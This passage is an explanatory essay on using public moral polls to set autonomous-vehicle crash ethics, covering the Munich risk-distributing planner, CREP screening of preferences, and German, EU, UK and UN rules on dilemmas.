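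National majorities create a similar problem at borders. Suppose one country's majority prefers right, its neighbour's prefers left, and every car keeps its home country's rule. If 10% of the vehicles on a road are foreign, 18% of random encounters are between a local and a foreign vehicle and end in a collision. The obvious solution is for each car to switch to the local rule when it crosses the border, as drivers already do with speed limits. Local pedestrians had a vote on that rule, though the visiting passenger did not. The two governments would still have to agree on a rule for encounters at the border itself.

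National majorities may rarely conflict in forced choices, because the Moral Machine's three clusters of countries differed mainly in how strong their preferences were, and majority rule ignores strength. Averaging and motion planners that use ethical weights respond to strength, so vehicles using them could behave differently across a border even where both majorities prefer the same outcome. Differences in driving customs may cause more trouble in practice. Tesla advises drivers in countries new to FSD to take extra care, because the software needs time to adapt to local roads and driving behaviour.

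### A planner that distributes risk

Choosing left or right is all or nothing, but most of what an AV decides is a matter of degree. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Maximilian Geisslinger and two colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, shows how ethical weights can enter these decisions. At each time step, the planner does the following:

1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each path creates for every road user nearby.
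2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is allowed only if no better level is available.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best available level.
4. It follows the cheapest path for one time step, then starts again.

As in the Google patent described earlier, risk is probability multiplied by harm. A neural network predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is, which gives the probability. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and represents the chance of a serious injury, based on American crash records. It depends partly on how much the collision changes each party's speed:

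Δv of A = (mass of B ÷ combined mass) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

Here, v_A and v_B are the two speeds and α is the angle of the collision. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. Because pedestrians and cyclists have no protection, the model treats them separately from people in vehicles. It does not use age, gender or any other personal characteristic, so it leaves out much of what the Moral Machine covered.

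For an ordinary path, the total cost combines risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. If no valid path remains, only risk counts. The risk cost has four parts:

- The Bayes term is the average risk across all road users. It favours the path with the lowest total risk.
- The equality term is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
- The maximin term is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power that reduces its influence.
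- The responsibility term reduces the weight of risks to people who helped to create them, for example by breaking traffic rules.

The following example uses invented risks to compare two ways for an AV to pass a cyclist while another car approaches. It covers the first two terms.

| | Pass close to the cyclist | Pass nearer the oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the AV's passenger | 0.01 | 0.03 |
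| Risk to the cyclist | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Bayes term (average risk) | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| Equality term (average difference) | 0.033 | 0.007 |

If only average risk counts, the AV passes close to the cyclist. If equality has more than one-eighth of the weight of average risk, the AV moves towards the oncoming car. A poll could help to set that weight. Because the weight is a single number, exaggerated answers would have little effect on the median, as with a median default for the ethical knob. Geisslinger and colleagues planned user studies to find out which weights people prefer.

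### What the simulations found

The Munich researchers tested their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were dangerous situations designed by hand. The team gave all the ethical principles equal weight and compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the AV's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk.

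Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the analysis focused on the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Everyone was safer under the two planners that accounted for risk than under the standard one. The AV faced roughly the same risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but the risk to others was substantially lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. Those two groups still faced more risk than the AV's occupants because a collision would hurt them more.

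This result weakens one assumption behind the prisoner's dilemma argument, that protecting others requires a large sacrifice from the passenger. Passengers gave up little in these scenarios, so they would have gained little by choosing the selfish planner. The finding concerns traffic risks in general and may not apply when somebody is certain to die.

The accidents in the simulations give weaker support, because total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of accidents and to inaccuracies in their risk estimates. Both explanations are reasonable, but the ethical planner's clearest success is still in reducing estimated risk, which it was designed to reduce.

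The simulated road users also followed fixed paths and did not react to the AV, so the tests cannot show what happens when two vehicles with different weights meet. In everyday traffic, the consequences may be mild. Suppose two cars, each 1.9 metres wide, pass on a road 5.5 metres wide. If each stays 0.6 metres from its edge of the road, 0.5 metres remain between them. If one moves out to 1 metre from its edge to give a pedestrian more room, the gap falls to 0.1 metres. Both planners would detect this and could slow down or wait, because they choose a new path at every time step. Conflicting weights are much more dangerous when the vehicles have no time to adjust.

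A later design, the perspective-switching planner in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, could reduce such conflicts. Planners usually define risk as possible harm to the AV itself, but this one can also use the collective risk to everyone. Two AVs that minimise the same collective risk, using the same information, share a goal, which they would not if each minimised only its own risk. They still need a way to break ties, because if both moving left and both moving right carry the same total risk, neither vehicle can predict from the shared goal alone which option the other will choose.

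### Pedestrians who exploit caution

A vehicle that always stops for pedestrians is predictable and therefore easy to exploit. This is another game of chicken, and a pedestrian who knows that the AV will always give way can step in front of it to save a few seconds. With a human driver, the pedestrian has to worry that the driver has not noticed them. People may also feel less reluctant to take advantage of a machine, in line with the "machine penalty" described earlier.

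Geisslinger and colleagues intend the responsibility term to discourage this behaviour. For each road user, the planner calculates a reachable set, the area that person could physically and legally reach in the time available. If a collision would happen outside this area because someone broke the rules, that person bears some responsibility. Responsibility is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. At 0.5, the risk to a pedestrian who ran into the road is meant to count half as much as usual in the Bayes term. Drivers of heavy vehicles also bear a little responsibility however they drive, because of the danger their vehicles pose.

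The published formula does not quite do this, because it divides the Bayes term by the number of road users but does not divide the responsibility term. With three road users, if one person's responsibility were above one-third, a path would score better for putting that person in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues say they want to prevent this, so it is probably a notation error, but an engineer who copied the formula would have to correct it.

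Even the corrected term would be a weak deterrent. If someone runs into the road and no valid path remains, the planner selects a path based on risk alone, not comfort or travel time. The car will still stop whenever stopping is safest, and the pedestrian will still save a few seconds. The discount changes the outcome only when protecting the pedestrian would endanger somebody else, for example if hard braking could cause a crash with the car behind.

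The responsibility term could also penalise people who are not exploiting anything, such as a small child running after a ball or, in the paper's example, a pedestrian running for their life from a pursuer. The planner can't reliably distinguish these people from someone who is just impatient. The researchers left the term out of their tests because the simulated road users did not react to the AV, so there is no evidence that the term changes anyone's behaviour.

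Moral Machine visitors had a moderate preference for sparing pedestrians who cross legally, which gives some support for discounting the risk to those who cross illegally. However, visitors were choosing who should die, not how much a small risk should count. A fine for deliberately obstructing traffic would be a more proportionate deterrent, though enforcing it with an AV's cameras would mean recording everyone else on the street.

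An AV must accept some risk, because a planner that refused all risk would rule out every path and the vehicle would never move. Engineers call this the freezing robot problem. Other drivers can exploit milder caution by cutting into the gap that an AV leaves ahead. If that happened often to cars in Sloth, their users would have a reason to switch to Hurry, and the default would protect fewer pedestrians.

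### Whether poll results are already on the road

Neither Tesla's manual nor the Munich paper names a developer that uses moral poll results in a deployed vehicle, though one may still do so. Tesla's manual lists no setting for whom to spare and mentions no survey, but an owner's manual is unlikely to include the weights inside a planner, and other companies may work differently. The Munich planner is open-source research software, and its equal weights were an example, not the result of a poll.

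Tesla's FSD does respond to other people's choices in one way, by setting its speed using historical data from other Tesla vehicles and the speed of surrounding traffic, as well as posted limits and the selected profile. These data record what drivers do, which may differ from what the public would approve of. If most drivers on a street exceed the limit by 10 km/h, the data will reflect that even if every resident would vote for slower traffic.

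## Limits on what a poll may decide: screening proposals and German law

Few people would mind a car slowing down on a street because the residents had voted for it, but many would object if it spared a banker over a cleaner because a poll favoured bankers. Majority rule, proportional response and user choice all work with whatever preferences people report, so somebody has to decide beforehand which preferences may count. Three philosophers have proposed a procedure for screening them, and German and European law already forbids vehicles from acting on several of the preferences that Moral Machine visitors expressed.

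### Screening preferences before using them

In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) reject the idea of simply programming vehicles with the public's strongest preferences. These vary by region. In the Eastern cluster of countries, the preference for sparing the young was weaker than the preference for sparing the law-abiding, and in the Southern cluster it was only slightly stronger than the preference for sparing people of high status. Some preferences are also unacceptable, however strong they are. The Moral Machine did not test whether visitors would save their own ethnic group first, but smaller studies have found that some people discriminate by race in such dilemmas.

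The other simple answer is to ignore the public and follow moral theory, but theories disagree about whether to kill one person to save five, and all of them arguably rely on somebody's intuitions. Philosophers' intuitions also shift with the wording of a question, so following theory could impose the intuitions of a small, unusual group instead of the majority's.

The alternative, which the three philosophers first outlined in 2019, adapts a method called reflective equilibrium. In its usual form, one person adjusts their judgements about particular cases and their general principles until the two fit together. CREP starts from the judgements of the public instead, and aims for a defensible policy without trying to establish which theory is true. It has three main stages:

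1. Researchers screen the survey data. They check that the answers do not depend on mood, wording or the order of the questions, that respondents understood the choice and had time to think, and that the sample represents the population.
2. Deliberators compare the remaining preferences with the moral theories that philosophers take seriously. A preference that several theories support has a strong claim to shape policy. One that most theories reject is dropped, however popular it is.
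3. Policymakers, with help from specialists and sometimes citizens' juries, turn the result into a proposal for the ordinary democratic process.

Savulescu and colleagues offer no fixed rule for handling a popular preference that some moral theories support and others reject. They suggest that a theory could be given more weight if it reflects the public's views. Polls would therefore have the most influence where reasonable people disagree.

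### Two preferences put through the procedure

The preference for saving more lives does well at the first stage. Savulescu and colleagues note that Moral Machine visitors gave similar answers whether they saw pictures or read descriptions, and that people generally behave as if more lives matter more. In a separate study of intensive care, 107 of 109 participants chose to save five lives over one, and the other two wanted to toss a coin.

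At the second stage, utilitarianism supports the preference for saving more people because more survivors usually means more well-being. Contractualism also supports it. Under that theory, the right rule is the one people would choose if they did not know their own position, and each person is more likely to be in the larger group. Kantian ethics does not support the preference because it rejects such trade-offs. The preference passes because two of the three theories support it.

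Savulescu and colleagues do not test the preference for people of higher status, but their method can be applied to it. The data come from the same website and pass the same general checks, so the result depends mostly on the theories.

| Theory | Saving more lives | Saving people of higher status |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Supports it | Rejects it, unless status predicts future well-being |
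| Contractualism | Supports it | Rejects it, unless status predicts future well-being |
| Kantianism | Rejects it on common readings | Rejects it |

The exception in the table matters because rich people tend to live longer. Savulescu and colleagues think that utilitarians would save the young partly because they have more life ahead of them, and the same reasoning could favour the rich. On balance, though, a preference for people of higher status fails the screening. Income is a poor guide to how long a particular pedestrian will live, and a policy of sparing the rich would humiliate and frighten everyone else. Participants in the intensive care study also tended to prefer a coin toss when life expectancies differed only slightly.

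That verdict required a judgement about how to apply the theories, and other deliberators might judge a closer case differently. Savulescu and colleagues leave the question of disability open, for example, because people disagree about how far it reduces well-being. They suggest that a vehicle might save a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but toss a coin between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

Their screening of the data is less convincing. They argue that the size of the Moral Machine sample eases worries about who took part, because it includes thousands of older people and women. But a 70-year-old who seeks out a website about fatal crashes may not think like other 70-year-olds, however many of them visit. Comparing pictures with text also misses the effect Bigman and Gray found when they added an equal-treatment option.

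Even careful screening would not remove the need for an aggregation rule, but it could change the rule's results. In an earlier example, proportional response caused additional deaths because 30% of respondents preferred an outcome that killed five people instead of one. That preference conflicts with most of the theories above. If the deliberators excluded it from the draw, the lottery would always save the five, as majority rule does. The minority would then have no influence, so the choice of theories needs as much scrutiny as the choice of aggregation rule.

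### Whether public support can make a choice right

In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), the philosopher John Harris reconstructs the case for the Moral Machine in four steps and rejects all of them. Researchers first find out what the public prefers. They then present the result as popular and as the best solution to survival dilemmas, presume that public agreement provides a moral licence, and treat this licence as permission to program vehicles to kill. The presumption that agreement provides a moral licence is the weakest step, since public opinion once supported slavery and the subordination of women.

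Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), who ran the poll, agree in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that experts should regulate ethical trade-offs and that a referendum should not decide them. They want those experts to know what the public thinks, so that the experts can either accommodate it or prepare to explain why they have not. They also say that the poll answers alone are not enough to inform the programming of AVs. Harris's objection therefore applies less to the poll than to the voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues built from it, which lets public opinion decide cases the law does not settle.

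But Awad and colleagues add in their reply that experts who cannot reach a consensus may use public preferences as a tie-breaker. Experts are most likely to disagree about difficult dilemmas, so a poll could determine the outcome in those cases, and somebody would still have to choose an aggregation rule.

A related complaint is that respondents are ill-informed, which is easier to fix for some questions than for others. A pollster can explain how an AV estimates risk, and a citizens' jury can spend days on the subject. But more information may not produce agreement, because well-informed people can still disagree about whether age matters.

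Researchers also disagree about whether people's behaviour should correct their survey answers. Savulescu and colleagues consider survey answers a weak basis for policy when they clearly conflict with what people do. They cite studies suggesting that people are more willing to sacrifice some to save others in virtual reality than in written dilemmas. Awad and colleagues regard a driver's reactions as irrelevant, because a vehicle can do what people would want on reflection instead of copying what they do in a panic. That is right for emergency manoeuvres, but behaviour is still useful evidence about which vehicles people will buy, because buyers have time to think.

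### Certain deaths and individual choices

A Moral Machine dilemma states exactly who will die. A real AV might estimate that swerving has a 60% chance of killing one person and that staying on course has a 40% chance of killing each of five people, and both estimates could be badly wrong. Recognising who is in danger is also difficult. One image-recognition system identified a green apple as an iPod because it had a label reading "iPod" stuck on it.

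Awad and colleagues defend simple dilemmas as controlled experiments, since a realistic crash would involve so many factors that the answers would apply only to that crash. They accept that such dilemmas do not settle how to distribute risk. In their example, conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One AV program would reduce these deaths to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs kill 20 people, so the preference for saving more lives does not help to choose between them. The Moral Machine's weak preference for pedestrians over passengers does not show whether saving 14 cyclists would justify the deaths of 14 more passengers, so a pollster would have to ask about that trade-off directly.

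*Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) argues that trolley problems ignore the social effects of a policy, because they treat the ethics of AVs as deciding what an individual should do while driving and then making that the rule for every vehicle. In Lin's example, a policy of always hitting the helmeted motorcyclist would discourage riders from wearing helmets, which a single driver's choice would not do.

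The history of these dilemmas supports the objection. In 1915, the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who could not stop in time but could steer towards different people. He asked whether a court should punish the driver afterwards and answered that it certainly should not. Excusing one person's split-second decision is a poor reason to program millions of cars to repeat it. Polls could partly address this by asking about policies and their long-term effects, but visitors to the Moral Machine judged one crash at a time.

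### Whose answers should count

Nobody has settled which population a poll should represent. Savulescu and colleagues want the data to reflect the population as a whole, and treat agreement across cultures as additional evidence for an intuition. But they point out that a regulator who wants to use the strongest preferences must choose between the world's and those of the jurisdiction where the vehicle operates.

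Whether a poll counts people or countries can reverse its result. Suppose three neighbouring countries plan a common rule that would give jaywalkers less protection. In the largest, with 80 million people, 40% support the rule. In the other two, with 5 million people each, 70% support it. The rule then has majority support in two of the three countries, but only about 43% support across their combined population.

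| How the poll counts votes | Support for the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 39 million of 90 million people (43%) | Rejected |
| One country, one vote | 2 of 3 countries | Adopted |
| Separate national rules | Depends on the country | Two countries adopt it |

The example is invented, but people do disagree about jaywalkers. Awad and colleagues looked at the five countries that a report by the consultancy KPMG ranked as most prepared for AVs. They expect that a rule making law-abiding pedestrians safer by putting jaywalkers at greater risk would be widely accepted in the Netherlands and Singapore, but think it could anger people in the United States, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

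National borders may also be the wrong way to decide whom to poll. People who live beside a busy road face more danger than those who drive along it once, and children walk to school but rarely answer surveys. A representative sample of adults gives no extra weight to people who are more exposed. A pollster could sample people according to the time they spend near traffic, but that would give a delivery driver far more influence than someone who works at home. Some extra weight for exposure seems fair because the aim is to decide who bears a risk, but ordinary sampling theory does not determine how much.

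### Germany's ethical rules

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a panel of 14 experts, published 20 rules in 2017, before the Moral Machine results were available. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, led the commission. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of a motoring club and a consumer federation. Three of the rules deal directly with unavoidable harm.

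- Rule 7 gives human life priority. A vehicle must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person.
- Rule 8 holds that nobody can standardise a genuine choice between one life and another, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.
- Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and also prohibits offsetting victims against one another. It allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Finally, those who help to create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved in it.

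The last part of Rule 9 can conflict with saving the most lives. Suppose the brakes fail in an AV with three passengers, and it can avoid a wall only by hitting a pedestrian on the pavement. A vehicle that minimised deaths would hit the pedestrian, but it should not do so under Rule 9, because the passengers chose to travel by car and the pedestrian had no part in creating the danger.

The ban on offsetting is harder to reconcile with reducing the number of injuries, and the members could not agree on a consistent explanation. One side relied on a ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the state may not kill innocent passengers on a hijacked aircraft to save people on the ground. The other side argued that a programmer does not know who the victims will be, and that if a program reduces every road user's risk equally, even those who later die had an interest in it beforehand.

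That condition is hard to meet. A program might cut the yearly risk of death from 10 in a million to 5 for people who usually travel in groups, but only to 9 for people who usually travel alone. Everyone would be safer, but not equally. The Commission refused to conclude that a vehicle may sacrifice one person to save several, but some members thought that minimising harm might be permissible when everyone involved is already in immediate danger.

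### What the 2021 Act leaves open

The German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, the bill that became the 2021 Autonomous Driving Act, aimed to move driverless vehicles from testing into regular operation. The Act requires these vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must weigh the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, it must not give anyone more or less weight because of personal characteristics.

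The Act therefore turns two parts of the Commission's work into law, the priority of human life and the ban on using personal features. It leaves out the general ban on offsetting victims but does not require a vehicle to save the larger group. If an AV must hit either five people or one, its manufacturer could cite the duty to reduce harm as a reason to save the five. A court might instead follow most German legal scholars, who read the constitution's guarantee of human dignity as a strict ban on trading lives against each other. That reading would restrict the preference for saving more people, one of the few on which the public, utilitarians and contractualists agree.

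One argument for filling this gap relies on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to protect life. If the law forbids vehicles to save the larger group, more people die. If it requires them to, the state shares responsibility for killing the smaller group. If no law covers the choice, manufacturers decide. More people would also die over time if vehicles had to choose at random than if they always saved the larger group. On this view, Article 2 neither requires nor prohibits a rule that saves the larger group, but the duty to protect life is a reason to adopt one.

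Defenders of this position distinguish a crash from the shooting down of a hijacked plane. They argue that a vehicle usually compares probabilities of harm instead of deliberately killing identified people, and that everyone on the road belongs to the same community of risk. This argument is persuasive when the vehicle moves a small risk from five people to one. It is weaker when that one person is almost certain to die, because comparing probabilities is then hard to distinguish from offsetting lives against each other. Road users also do not all benefit equally, as the example of people who travel alone shows.

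Only a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights could settle the point, and the court often leaves states some discretion on difficult questions. In Austria, legal scholars disagree about whether human dignity prohibits such a rule. A country free to decide either way could consult a poll on whether to save the larger group.

German regulators closed one gap in 2022, after a Mercedes representative said that its self-driving cars would put their occupants first. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a decree setting detailed requirements for such vehicles, includes what lawyers call the "Mercedes rule". If a vehicle can save its occupants only by endangering others, it must not give protecting its occupants priority over protecting those others. Parliament last amended the decree in May 2026.

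### Poll results and settings that the rules exclude

The table compares the Moral Machine's nine preferences with the 2021 Act and the 2022 decree.

| Moral Machine preference | Position under the Act and decree |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Required |
| More lives over fewer | Unresolved |
| Young over elderly | Forbidden |
| Lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers | Not directly addressed |
| Higher social status over lower | Forbidden |
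| Fit over less fit | Forbidden |
| Women over men | Forbidden |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Not forbidden, but the opposite is |
| Staying on course over swerving | Not directly addressed |

The Act does not clearly prevent a vehicle from taking into account that a person is crossing against a red light, because that is an action rather than a personal characteristic. The law and the screening procedure differ most clearly on age. Savulescu and colleagues would let large age differences count if further deliberation supported it, but the Act forbids this no matter how many respondents or philosophers support it.

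The ban on personal characteristics would remove most of the detail from the voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues built, because most of its features count characters by type. A lawful version could distinguish humans from animals and count people, but it could not distinguish a doctor from a homeless person. The Act would also rule out a lottery weighted by respondents' views on age, but not an even coin toss.

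*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) shows what might be left for a poll to decide. In its design, every road user has a claim not to be harmed, which grows stronger with the severity of the likely injury. Each also has a "valence", an adjustment that can reflect what the public finds acceptable. Evans and colleagues read the Commission's ban as allowing these adjustments to depend on little more than the type of road user, such as cyclist or pedestrian. A German poll could therefore ask how much extra protection cyclists should have, but not whether young cyclists deserve more than old ones.

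User choice faces a tighter limit. On the most natural reading, the Mercedes rule forbids any setting of the ethical knob above 0.5, because the vehicle would then give a pedestrian's life less weight than its passenger's. That rules out the egoistic mode, the upper limit of 0.75 and the default of 0.67 used as examples earlier. Counting only absolute priority for passengers as subordination, as a manufacturer might, would defeat much of the rule's purpose. All six rankings that Millan-Blanquel and colleagues offer users would also break the rule, because they put a vehicle's own passengers ahead of people in other vehicles.

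The Mercedes rule does not prevent a passenger who travels alone from choosing a setting below 0.5. The Commission opposed any duty to sacrifice oneself for others, so an altruistic setting fits its position better as an option than as a mandatory ethics setting. In the earlier crash with three passengers and one pedestrian, an impartial setting, which counts every life equally, would lead the vehicle to kill the pedestrian. Rule 9 does not allow this, although the decree may, because the vehicle subordinates nobody.

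### The EU, the United Kingdom and the United Nations

The EU's 2022 technical rules for fully automated vehicles set similar limits. They prohibit any weighting of people by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable, and forbid vehicles from prioritising the protection of people inside over that of people outside. They also state that crash avoidance should take road users' vulnerability into account, which gives some support to extra protection for pedestrians and cyclists. Like the German Act, the rules do not specify whether a vehicle should hit one person to save five.

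That omission follows the advice of an expert group appointed by the European Commission. The group's report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), offers no general solution to dilemmas and recommends involving the public in resolving them. It also notes that an AV that normally minimises risk may have difficulty detecting when a dilemma begins. The EU has therefore ruled out some answers, and its advisers want the public to help decide the rest.

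The EU rules still apply to few vehicles. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a report by the German parliament's research service, explains that EU approval for vehicles that can drive without supervision in defined conditions covers only small series of up to 1,500 vehicles. German law confines such vehicles to approved operating areas. As of May 2026, neither these vehicles nor less automated cars, whose drivers must take over on request, were on German roads in significant numbers. Manufacturers therefore have little experience of how courts or regulators interpret the rules on dilemmas.

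The United Kingdom relies on a general safety standard. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles, with the aim of making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Ministers must first consult organisations that represent businesses, road users and road safety interests. The Act has no equivalent of the German ban on using personal characteristics and sets no rule on whose life a vehicle should put first. It therefore leaves more room than German law for polls and user settings, although other laws, including those on discrimination, might restrict manufacturers.

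United Nations vehicle regulations, which many countries use for approving cars, focus on preventing crashes. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, mainly for motorways. It requires a system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another, but does not rank victims for cases where it cannot. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, studies and companies regard the lack of internationally harmonised rules and technical standards as the main obstacle to selling highly automated vehicles widely. Until countries agree on such rules, a manufacturer may need to remove a user setting, or a weight based on a national poll, before selling the same car abroad.
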